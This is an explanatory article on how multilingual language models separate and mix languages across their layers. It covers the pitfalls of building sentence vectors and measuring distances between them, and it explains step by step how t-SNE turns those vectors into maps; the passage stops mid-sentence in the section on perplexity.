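# How multilingual language models arrange languages across their layers, and what t-SNE plots can show of it

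## What a map of languages inside a model is a map of

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns from text in many languages and uses one set of parameters for all of them. Google's multilingual BERT, an early and much-studied example, learned from the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Such a model represents a sentence as long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as a position in a space, so one can check whether a French sentence lies nearer to other French sentences or to its English translation. A map of languages plots these positions with a colour for each language. Many published maps use t-SNE, which flattens the space to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours close together.

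There is no obvious reason for the languages to share any region of the space. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, point out that multilingual BERT gets no marker for the language of a text, and nothing in its training explicitly rewards similar vectors for translations. Shared vocabulary, such as "DNA" or "Paris", might link the languages. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested this with small two-language models. They trained each model on a sentence-inference task in English and then tested it in French, Russian or Chinese. Removing every shared token lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points on average, while giving each language its own copy of the lower six of the eight layers lowered it by 22.6. Sharing parameters therefore mattered far more than sharing words. They hypothesize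 that text in different languages produces similarly shaped sets of vectors, and that a model saves capacity by laying one set over another.

### From text to hidden states

A tokenizer first cuts the sentence "The flower is red." and its French translation, "La fleur est rouge.", into tokens. These are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens next in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

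A learned dictionary holds one vector for each token, 4,096 numbers long in the smallest Llama-2. Looking up the tokens gives layer 0. Context plays no part yet: "red" has the same vector in every sentence, "rouge" has a different one, and the full stop at the end of both sentences has a single vector for both. Then 32 transformer blocks work on the vectors in turn, and each block adds something to every vector:

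$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $j$, the vector for that token after block $j$. The function $f_j$ is block $j$, which contains an attention step that brings in information from tokens up to and including $i$, and a feed-forward network. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer.

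At layer 0 the hidden state of "red" is a dictionary entry. After one block it can already contain something of "The flower is". By the last block it has a different job, because training has tuned all the blocks so that the final vector is good for predicting the token that follows. The model multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields a score $z_t$ for every token $t$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities:

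$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

After "The flower is red" a competent model favours punctuation or English words, and after "La fleur est rouge" punctuation or French ones.

So the two sentences differ near the input, because their tokens differ, and near the output, because the likely next tokens differ. The model can represent them alike only in between. The same holds for multilingual BERT and for XLM-R, a later model for 100 languages, although their hidden states draw on the words to both sides, and they predict tokens that were hidden anywhere in the sentence during training.

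A map usually shows each sentence as one point, but the model produces one vector per token. Researchers therefore reduce each sentence to a single vector, usually the mean of its token vectors or the vector of its last token. They do this separately at each layer, so each map shows only one layer, and the same sentences have different vectors at another.

### Distance, centroids and neighbours

Two dimensions are enough to show the measurements. Suppose that a model held these four sentence vectors at some layer:

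| Meaning | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| The bank is closed | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |

The Euclidean distance between two points is the length of the straight line between them. The English dog sentence is 2 away from the English bank sentence and 3 away from its translation, so its nearest neighbour is the other English sentence. With more data, one would take the $k$ nearest neighbours, say the ten closest vectors, and count how many come from other languages.

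Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The English dog sentence scores 0.86 with its translation, 0.89 with the English bank sentence and 0.99 with the French bank sentence, which differs from it in both language and meaning. The nearest neighbour has changed because the measure changed, while the points stayed the same, so a statement about neighbours is incomplete unless it names the measure used.

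The centroid of a language is the mean of its sentence vectors, which is (1, 2) for English and (4, 2) for French. A language's offset is its centroid minus the mean of all four points, (2.5, 2), which gives (−1.5, 0) for English and (1.5, 0) for French. Subtracting each language's centroid from its sentence vectors makes the translations coincide, at (0, −1) and (0, 1).

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, proposed that a sentence vector consists roughly of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. In their follow-up, *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), they used cosine distance to search for the translations of 3,000 sentences in six languages. Subtracting each language's centroid raised the success rate from 77.6% to 83.8% in multilingual BERT and from 88.3% to 92.3%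 in XLM-R. A linear projection fitted on a small set of parallel sentences reached 98.3% and 99.6%, so a constant shift accounts for only part of the difference between languages.

### Family, region, script and resource level

Languages may lie together on a map for several reasons, and researchers sort languages by family, region, script and resource level. A family is a group of languages that linguists trace to a common ancestor, and its members tend to have similar vocabulary and grammar. Telugu, for example, is a Dravidian language. Region is the part of the world listed for a language in a dataset, such as Africa for Swahili. Script is the writing system, such as Arabic script for Urdu. Resource level is how much text is available in the language, and Javanese counts as low-resource. These four examples come from the list of 31 languages in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations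 of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2025).

Languages that share one label can differ in another. Hindi and Urdu belong to the same family and region, but Hindi is written in a different script, Devanagari, and the list marks it as high-resource and Urdu as low-resource. Many linguists regard Serbian and Croatian as forms of one language, yet Serbian is commonly written in Cyrillic and Croatian in the Latin alphabet. In *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019) found that Serbian and Croatian were each other's closest neighbours in a translation model for 103 languages, even in the token vectors that enter the network, where the two had no tokens in common.

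Resource level is the least natural of the labels because it describes a collection of text more than a language. The assignments can be surprising. For example, the same list of 31 languages labels Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource.

### Clusters, mixing and language identity

Discussions of these maps often confuse three claims that need separate evidence. Languages form clusters when sentences in one language lie closer to each other than to sentences in other languages. Languages mix when a sentence's nearest neighbours come from other languages. A layer carries no language identity when a text's language cannot be determined from the layer's vectors.

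In the toy example, the languages form clusters and do not mix. If the French sentences move left to (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 3), each sentence's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is its translation, half a unit away, so the languages mix completely at $k = 1$. Yet a vertical line at 1.25 still separates English from French without error. Language identity is lost only when the French points land exactly on the English ones.

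Well-separated language clusters show that language identity is present, since one could identify the language of a new sentence by finding the closest centroid. If language identity is completely absent, there can be no language clusters, and a sentence's neighbours must come from all languages in proportion to their numbers. But mixing does not show whether language identity is present, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for a small, consistent difference between languages that hardly affects which sentences are near each other. Clusters and mixing can also coexist at different scales. For example, Danish and Swedish sentences might be mixed together in one group that is far from a group of Hindi and Urdu sentences.

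Real models show why the distinction matters. In the six-language test above, XLM-R often placed a sentence closer to its translation than to any other sentence in the target language. Yet a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's sentence vectors, still identified the right language out of 73 for 95% of sentences at the best layer. The translation test doesn't measure mixing either, because it searched only the target language and so excluded a sentence's neighbours in its own language. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) reports something similar for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. Clusters of Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences overlap somewhat at layer 8 and much less at layer 16, but a classifier for about 200 languages does almost equally well at every layer.

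The language assigned to a hidden state can depend on the method used to identify it. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares two methods on the same vectors. One finds which language's cloud of vectors the hidden state falls in, and the other maps the hidden state to the model's output vocabulary and checks the language of the resulting words. The first method showed languages mixing at earlier layers, while the second gave sharper signals of particular languages and a stronger bias towards English.

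### The three-stage picture

In the common account of multilingual models, languages are separate in the early layers, mixed in the middle layers and separate again in the late layers. This fits the path of the flower sentence well, which makes the account plausible but also worth checking. The account grew out of several experiments between 2019 and 2024 that did not all measure the same property.

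In June 2019 Pires and colleagues fed 5,000 pairs of parallel sentences to multilingual BERT and computed the average displacement from English to German at each layer. They added this displacement to each English sentence vector and checked whether the nearest German vector was the correct translation. Accuracy was above 50% in all but the lowest layers and fell again in the last few. They suggested that the final layers need more language-specific information to predict a missing word. These results show the same rise and fall as the later picture, but for translation matching after a correction for language. They described the languages as "separated in space" before this correction.

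Libovický and colleagues found a similar peak in 2020, when translation matching worked best at layer 8 of 12 in both multilingual BERT and XLM-R. In November 2019, they had drawn an early t-SNE map of language centroids at that layer of multilingual BERT, and the languages grouped largely by family.

In *First Align, then Predict* (January 2021), the source of the phrase that later authors borrow most often, Muller, Elazar and colleagues described multilingual BERT as two parts stacked on each other. They reset pairs of layers to random values, trained the model on an English task and tested it in English and other languages. For grammatical parsing, resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 points in the other languages. Resetting layers 11 and 12 made almost no difference in English and slightly improved the other languages. They concluded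 that the lower layers align the languages and that the upper layers are "task-specific" and "language-agnostic". The second stage of this account is nearly the opposite of a return to separate languages.

In their measurements, similarity between English and Russian sentences followed the familiar hump, rising to about 78% at layer 5 and then declining. But part of that decline may come from the similarity measure, CKA. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, found that CKA misses similarity in layers 6 to 11 that a neuron-by-neuron correlation detects.

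Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared 88 languages in XLM-R. After they subtracted each language's mean, the languages were most similar in the middle and late-middle layers. The means themselves remained separate. In the earlier layers and the final layer, languages grouped more by script.

The account with three named stages came from work on models that generate text. Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 short prompts, such as one asking for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur", and applied the unembedding matrix to the hidden states of every layer instead of only the last. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Then the probability of the English word, "flower", rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the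 end. The researchers named the three phases input space, concept space and output space, and argued that the concept space merely lies closer to English than to other languages. English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text, so models trained on a more even mix of languages may not show the same lean towards English. The experiment also doesn't show which sentences lie near each other, because it only measures which words can be read out of a hidden state.

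In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) call three general phases "the current main theory". *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on steering a model's output language, repeats a layer-by-layer progression as background. Wilie and colleagues state the claim in terms of clusters, which t-SNE maps can show. In Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, they report minimal overlap between clusters at layers 0 and 32, and overlaps across language families and regions at layer 16. These overlaps mainly involve high-resource languages, and some languages remain outside them.

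## Choosing the texts, the layers and the vectors

Before mapping Aya Expanse, Wilie and colleagues had to choose the sentences, the layers and the type of sentence vector. All three choices affect which languages appear next to each other on the maps.

### What parallel sentences hold fixed

If the Swahili sentences on a map came from a Bible translation and the English ones from hotel reviews, the two groups would probably lie apart. But the gap could reflect subject matter as much as language. Parallel sentences rule out this explanation because they have the same meaning in every language.

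A common source of texts is FLORES-200, which Meta built to test machine translation. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced it, describes a set of 3,001 sentences taken from English-language Wikimedia projects, with versions in 204 languages. Professional translators wrote the other versions, and a separate group of native speakers reviewed them. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), which covers the smaller first edition, reports that the sentences average about 20 words and come from 1,175 news, children's and travel articles. Since each article supplies about three sentences on average, a sentence may have close neighbours in its own language simply because they share a topic.

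Of the 3,001 sentences, the makers released 997 as a development part and 1,012 as a second part, and withheld the other 992. Wilie and colleagues do not say which part they used, but their 30,907 samples in 31 languages come to 997 per language, the size of the development part.

Texts with the same content still differ in more than language. Every non-English version in FLORES is translated from English, and translators often stay close to the source, so its French may resemble English more than ordinary French does. Translation quality also varies. For the first edition, reviewers rated a 20% sample of the translations and accepted a score of 90 out of 100, according to *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (2024), which supplies corrections for Xitsonga and three other languages. If translations into low-resource languages contain more errors, those languages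 may lie further out on a map partly for that reason. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) compare translated mathematics problems in *Beyond Accuracy* and call what they measure "language-associated variation", because translation changes wording and tokenization as well as language.

### Token counts

Some languages need 1.5 to 5 times as many tokens as English for the same content, according to measurements by Petrov and colleagues that Mitra and Kumar (2026) cite in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. Mitra and Kumar argue that this difference in token count alone can change how similar two sentence vectors look.

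Their argument treats each token's hidden state as a shared vector $\mu$, common to all tokens at that layer, plus random noise. Averaging over $n$ tokens leaves $\mu$ unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. The mean of a long sequence therefore points more nearly along $\mu$, and so do the means of all other long sequences. For two unrelated sequences of $m$ and $n$ tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

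$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\;\sqrt{1+\rho/n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of $\mu$. In their simulation with random vectors, $\rho$ is about 41. At that value the formula gives 0.33 for two sequences of 20 tokens and 0.59 for two of 60, although neither pair has any content in common. A language that the tokenizer cuts into many small pieces would seem closer to everything.

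The effect should be weaker in real sentences, because their tokens are not independent. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of the two token counts accounted for 23% of the variance in cosine similarity across 442 English–French pairs, and 33% across 428 English–German pairs. Part of this may reflect real differences in meaning, since pairs of very unequal length probably include looser translations. Mitra and Kumar also list the Llama-2 study by Wendler and colleagues among the affected work, but its central result came from reading words out of hidden states and does not depend on token means.

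### The last token or the mean

In a left-to-right model, only the last token has access to the whole sentence, which is a reason to use its vector to represent the sentence. But that token is usually a full stop, and in the late layers its vector mainly serves to predict how the next sentence begins. The mean of all the token vectors draws on every word, but it also includes early tokens that had little context.

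*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the mean with the last token's vector for building vectors that push a model towards a language. The mean worked better, which the paper attributes to the last token's sensitivity to position and punctuation. Vectors can do well on that task by capturing language identity, so the result does not show that the mean also captures meaning better. According to *LinguaMap* (2026), the mean also has a practical advantage, because comparing translations token by token would require matching sequences of different lengths, which adds noise.

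The choice matters most at layer 0. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes two ways models keep track of word order. GPT-2, an early English model from OpenAI, adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors before the first block. Llama handles position inside the attention steps and adds no position vector at the input.

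In a model of the second kind, the full stop has one fixed vector at layer 0, so with last-token vectors the 997 English sentences and the 997 French ones would nearly all fall on a single point. The Chinese and Hindi sentences would fall on other points, because those languages use different full stops. The map would show only which punctuation mark ends each sentence. In GPT-2 the full stop's vector would also depend on its position, so the map would sort sentences by their number of tokens.

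The mean at layer 0 is a bag of tokens:

$$\bar{h}^{(0)} = \sum_t \frac{c_t}{n}\, e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the dictionary vector of token $t$, $c_t$ is how often the token occurs in the sentence, and $n$ is the total number of tokens. "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." get identical vectors. Languages lie close together if they use many of the same tokens, which mostly means they share a script and have similar vocabulary. A mean-based map of layer 0 can therefore show clear language groups before the model has processed anything.

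Wilie and colleagues do not state which sentence vector they used for their maps, but they probably averaged over tokens. Their layer 0 map has separate groups for many languages in Latin script, which last-token vectors could not produce in a model without position vectors at the input. This reasoning does not hold if their layer 0 is really the output of the first block.

### Which layer is the middle one

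A model with 32 blocks has 33 sets of hidden states, numbered from layer 0 to layer 32 if the count begins with the token vectors. Many researchers number the blocks instead, starting from 0. Punglia and colleagues number the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B from 0 to 27, so their layer 0 is the first block. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) counts the attention step and the feed-forward step as separate blocks, so the smallest Llama-2 has 64 blocks, and its block 4 is layer 2 here.

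The last layer needs particular care because part of the change between the last two maps may come from normalisation alone. After the final block, most current models rescale each token's vector before multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. In Llama and Qwen this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, then multiplies it by the square root of the number of dimensions and by a learned factor for each dimension. Ning and colleagues found that the average length of the vectors rises sharply in the last block and drops after this normalisation. For Llama models, Hugging Face's Transformers library returns the final set of hidden states after normalisation and all the others before it.

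Expressing a layer's position as a fraction of depth makes models of different lengths comparable, since layer 16 is halfway through Aya Expanse 8B but at the end of Llama 3.2 1B. For example, *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the similarity between English and other languages at the last input token levels off from a relative depth of about 0.5. Languages can differ least after the halfway layer, however. Punglia and colleagues fitted a small set of language directions in four models and measured how much of the difference between translations lay along them. The share was lowest at 51 to 67% of depth, so a single map at 50% could miss the low point.

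### Very large values

A few very large values can outweigh all the rest of a hidden state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that two of the 4,096 dimensions in the smallest Llama-2 model take enormous values at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557, while the median size of all values was about 0.2. Setting four of these enormous values to zero ruined the model's predictions, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference. The model's predictions evidently depend on them as constants, and they carry hardly any information about the particular sentence.

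They can still distort a map. If a sentence has 25 tokens and its translation has 50, the first token alone adds about 102 to the shorter version's mean in the largest dimension, and about 51 to the longer version's. If the other 4,094 values were around 0.3 in size, their combined length would be only 19. The Euclidean distance between the two means would then mainly reflect token counts, and languages with similar token counts would be plotted closer together.

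These values also rise and fall in step with the three-stage picture. In the smallest Llama-2 model, they appear at layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same rise, plateau and fall in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump to one early layer, where the first token's values become hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. Any two sentence averages that include such a token will point in similar directions in the middle layers, whether or not the sentences are translations of each other.

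High similarity in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning unless unrelated sentences score lower. Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, report that the average cosine similarity between translations in Qwen2.5-0.5B is 0.591 in the first layer, 0.922 in the middle layer and 0.375 in the last. Large values shared across the vectors could produce part of that peak. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, make a more informative comparison by measuring similarity for unrelated sentence pairs as well as translations.

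Leaving the first token out of the mean removes much of the problem, and Ning and colleagues often exclude it from their plots. The token has to stay in the input, because otherwise the next token becomes the first and may get the large values. Last-token vectors can have the same problem. *House of Cards* (2024) shows that in Mistral-7B the large values appear at the first full stop, which is often the last token of a single sentence. If a special token marks the beginning of the text, the large values appear there instead. A tokenizer setting that adds or omits this marker can therefore change every last-token vector in the middle layers.

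In some models a single dimension remains dominant at ordinary tokens. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) takes the average difference between negated and plain sentences in each of four languages and compares these difference vectors by cosine. In Gemma-3-4B one dimension held 85.5 to 92.6% of their squared length. Setting it to zero lowered the average similarity between languages from 0.960 to 0.643, but hardly affected how well the vectors could add or remove a negation. In Gemma-3-1B the similarity rose from 0.540 to 0.642, and in the Llama and Qwen models it barely moved. Sentence vectors from Llama and Qwen could still be dominated by one dimension, because each test sentence followed an instruction, so the tokens measured were never the first token or the first full stop.

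### Centring, cosine distance and standardising

Researchers have several ways to limit such dimensions. Their effects are easy to confuse, but the four toy sentences from the previous section can show them. Suppose that each vector has a third, large value that has nothing to do with language or meaning: 100 for the English dog sentence and the French bank sentence, and 110 for the other two. The English dog sentence is now (1, 1, 100), and its relation to the others depends on the treatment:

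| Comparison with the English dog sentence | English bank | French dog | French bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 10.20 | 10.44 | 3.61 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9994 |
| Cosine similarity after centring | −0.84 | −0.93 | 0.77 |
| Euclidean distance after standardising | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The English dog sentence's nearest neighbour by Euclidean distance is the sentence that shares neither its language nor its meaning. Cosine similarity helps when some vectors are longer than others, but it helps little here because one dimension sets the direction of every vector, so all the scores are just below 1.

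Centring subtracts the mean of all the vectors from each vector. This leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, since every vector moves by the same amount. It changes cosine similarity, because it removes the direction that all the vectors share. In the example, the differences in the third dimension are still larger than those in the other dimensions, and the wrong sentence now ranks clearly first.

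Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so all dimensions vary equally. The third dimension still adds noise, but it is one of three dimensions here and would be one of 4,096 in Llama-2. But standardising also magnifies dimensions that hardly vary and may contain little of interest. The mean and standard deviation should come from all languages together, because subtracting a separate mean for each language would remove the language offsets that the map is supposed to show.

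Timkey and van Schijndel, in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), make the strongest case for this step. In the models they studied, one to five dimensions drove the variation in similarity, and removing a single dimension often completely changed which tokens counted as similar. They concluded that neither cosine nor Euclidean distance is informative without a correction such as standardising. Wilie and colleagues got the same result with both distances for their neighbour counts, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the same few dimensions can dominate both.

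The correction affects some texts more than others. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares rankings of cosine similarities in LLaMA2 before and after standardising. The rank correlation between the two was 0.960 for one set of English sentences and 0.650 for another. Running the analysis with and without the correction takes little extra work and shows whether it affects a particular map.

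### How five studies made their vectors

Papers often differ in several of these choices, so when their results disagree, it is hard to tell whether the models are the cause. Martins and Dunn, for example, standardised the vectors at each layer and excluded the padding tokens that fill up short sentences in a batch. Wilie and colleagues do not say whether they scaled the vectors before running t-SNE.

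| Study | Model and texts | Sentence vector | Layers | Scaling and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilie and colleagues | Aya Expanse 8B and others; FLORES-200, 31 languages, 997 sentences each, part not stated | Not stated | 0, 16 and 32 of 32 in the main maps | Scaling not stated; t-SNE, and neighbour counts with Euclidean and cosine distance |
| Martins and Dunn | Llama 3.2 1B; 400,000 parallel sentences from the European Parliament in three languages, repeated with TED talks | Mean over tokens, without padding | 1, 8 and 16 of 16 in the main text | Standardised at each layer; cosine distance to centroids |
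| Tezuka and Inoue | LLaMA3-8B and others; 1,000 parallel questions in each of five languages | Last token | All 32 | PCA plots; cosine similarity for scoring neurons, with similar results from Euclidean distance |
| Lopo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B; FLORES-200 and six other collections | Mean over tokens for the language vectors | First, middle and last | Cosine similarity between translations |
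| Punglia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and three others; translated mathematics problems in eleven languages | Last token of the prompt | All, numbered from 0 | One of two methods subtracts the mean over a problem's translations and scales to unit length |

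## How t-SNE turns the vectors into a picture

A flat picture cannot preserve all the distances among 30,907 sentence vectors. t-SNE is designed to preserve each point's nearest neighbours, and it loses most of the large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton developed it from an older method, stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008).

t-SNE has no formula that converts a vector into a position in the plane. It starts with one point per sentence and moves the points in small steps until the pattern of neighbours in the plane resembles the pattern in the full space. This requires a measure of closeness for each space and a measure of the mismatch between them.

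### Affinities in the original space

The algorithm first turns distances into affinities. The affinity $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of drawing point $j$ in a lottery for the neighbour of point $i$, where closer points have better chances:

$$g_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} g_{ik}}$$

Here $d_{ij} = \|x_i - x_j\|$ is the Euclidean distance between the sentence vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, and $\sigma_i$ is the width of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centred on point $i$. A narrow curve gives nearly all the affinity to the closest points, and widening it spreads the affinity over more points.

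Suppose a point has three neighbours at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9, and $2\sigma^2 = 4$. The exponentials are $e^{-1/4} = 0.779$, $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and $e^{-9/4} = 0.105$, which add up to 1.252. Dividing each by this total gives affinities of about 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. The last neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its affinity is less than a seventh as large.

Perplexity measures how widely the affinities are spread:

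$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$$

In the example $H$ is 1.25, so the perplexity is about 2.4. Three equal affinities would give a perplexity of exactly 3, and a single affinity of 1 would give 1. Perplexity is like a count of neighbours that allows fractions.

The user sets the perplexity, and the algorithm finds the width that produces it, separately for every point. According to *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024), perplexity always rises with the width, so only one width fits. A binary search closes in on it by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the user had asked for a perplexity of 2 in the example, the search could run like this:

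| $2\sigma^2$ | Affinities | Perplexity | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.08 | 2.37 | narrower |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.18, 0.01 | 1.72 | wider |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.26, 0.05 | 2.11 | narrower |
| 2.5 | 0.75, 0.22, 0.03 | 1.94 | wider |
| 2.75 | 0.72, 0.24, 0.04 | 2.03 | narrower |

It would end at about 2.7.

Since each point has its own width, the overall scale of its distances does not affect its affinities. If all three neighbours were twice as far away, the search would double $\sigma$ and return the same affinities. A Telugu sentence far from everything else and a Danish sentence in a dense cluster therefore have the same effective number of neighbours.

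The affinity from $i$ to $j$ usually differs from the affinity from $j$ to $i$, because the two points have different widths. t-SNE averages the two and divides by the number of points, $n$, so that the affinities of all pairs add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

In a data set of four points, affinities of 0.62 in one direction and 0.40 in the other would give 1.02/8, or about 0.13.

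This averaging also helps with outliers. Suppose the other sentences have almost no affinity towards an isolated Telugu sentence. Its own affinities towards them still add up to 1, so its position still affects how well the map fits the affinities. Van der Maaten and Hinton rejected a more obvious definition, which used a single formula for the pair and no averaging, because all the affinities of an outlier would be close to zero, and its point could then lie almost anywhere without making the fit worse.

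### Affinities in the plane, and the crowding problem

The positions in the plane, $y_i$ and $y_j$, also need affinities. SNE used a Gaussian curve here as well, which causes a problem because a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from each other, but a plane can hold only three such points. If the centroids of 31 languages were all equally far apart, an exact picture would need 30 dimensions.

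Volume causes a related difficulty, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. Most of a point's neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud can therefore lie at a moderate distance, and the plane has too little room at that distance for all of them. If the map shows the small distances correctly, it has to place many moderately distant points much too far away. In SNE, each of these points then exerts a weak pull back towards the others, and together the many weak pulls squeeze the points into the middle of the map and close the gaps between clusters.

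In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) give an example with ten equally separated clusters in ten dimensions. They flattened each cluster separately, then arranged the clusters to match the original distances as closely as possible. The clusters formed a ring with a radius of 4.40, but their average diameter was 7.32, so only about four could fit on the ring without overlapping.

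t-SNE replaces the Gaussian curve in the plane with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}$$

If the nearest of the three neighbours in the worked example is 0.5 away from the point in the plane, a Gaussian curve of the form $\exp(-d^2)$ would require the other two to lie at distances of 1 and 1.5 to keep the same ratios between the affinities. With the t-distribution, they have to lie at 1.28 and 2.87, so the farthest neighbour is nearly six times as far away as the nearest, instead of three times. This spreads moderately distant points over a larger area and leaves room for gaps between clusters. The gaps on a t-SNE map therefore come partly from the curve, and their width does not measure how far apart the languages are in the model.

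### Moving the points

The mismatch between the two sets of affinities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss is zero when every $q_{ij}$ equals its $p_{ij}$. Separating two close neighbours raises it much more than placing two unrelated sentences side by side. A pair with an affinity of 0.10 in the original space and only 0.01 in the plane adds $0.10 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$ to the loss. With the two values swapped, the pair contributes −0.023. Such a pair raises the loss only indirectly, because the values of $q$ have to add up to 1 and an excess for one pair leaves less for the others.

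The algorithm reduces the loss by gradient descent, which means that it works out how the loss would change if a point moved slightly and then moves the point in the direction that lowers it. The gradient for point $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j \left(p_{ij} - q_{ij}\right)\left(y_i - y_j\right)\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}$$

When $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart on the map and the step brings them closer. When $p_{ij}$ is smaller, the step pushes them apart.

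Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, a guide written for biologists, rearrange the loss to separate these forces. With $w_{ij}$ as the top line of the fraction for $q_{ij}$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

$$-\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log w_{ij} + \log \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

The first term shrinks when neighbours move together. It involves only pairs with a noticeable affinity in the original space, so each point is pulled only toward its neighbours. The second term shrinks when points move apart, and it applies to all pairs equally. The finished map balances this repulsion against the attraction between neighbours.

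During the first steps, most programs strengthen the attraction by multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant, which is called early exaggeration. Neighbours then gather in tight clumps with a lot of empty space between them, so the clumps can move past each other more easily. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. Current programs use a factor of 12 for the first 250 steps by default, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020).

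*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017) reports that the early exaggeration phase does essentially all the clustering and that the later steps only rearrange the points. Coda and colleagues warn that if the data are only weakly clustered, this phase has to stop early enough or it will create false clusters.

The learning rate and the number of steps also affect whether the process reaches a stable result. The learning rate controls the size of the steps. Its usual default of 200 can be too low for large data sets, and Kobak and Berens recommend $n/12$ whenever that is higher. For 30,907 sentences this is about 2,600, or about 640 in scikit-learn, a popular Python library whose gradient includes the factor of 4 that other programs leave out. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) found no fixed number of steps that works for all data. They advise continuing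 until the picture stops changing, and they treat strangely pinched shapes as a sign of stopping too early.

### Perplexity with 31 parallel languages

Van der Maaten and Hinton gave 5 to 50 as the typical range for perplexity. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* notes that this rule of thumb has no known theoretical basis. Wilie and colleagues tried 5, 15, 30 and 50 on Aya Expanse.

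Parallel sentences give these numbers a concrete meaning. Each sentence has 30 translations and, with 997 sentences per language, 996 other sentences in its own language. The neighbourhood that t-SNE tries to preserve then depends on both the perplexity and the layer:

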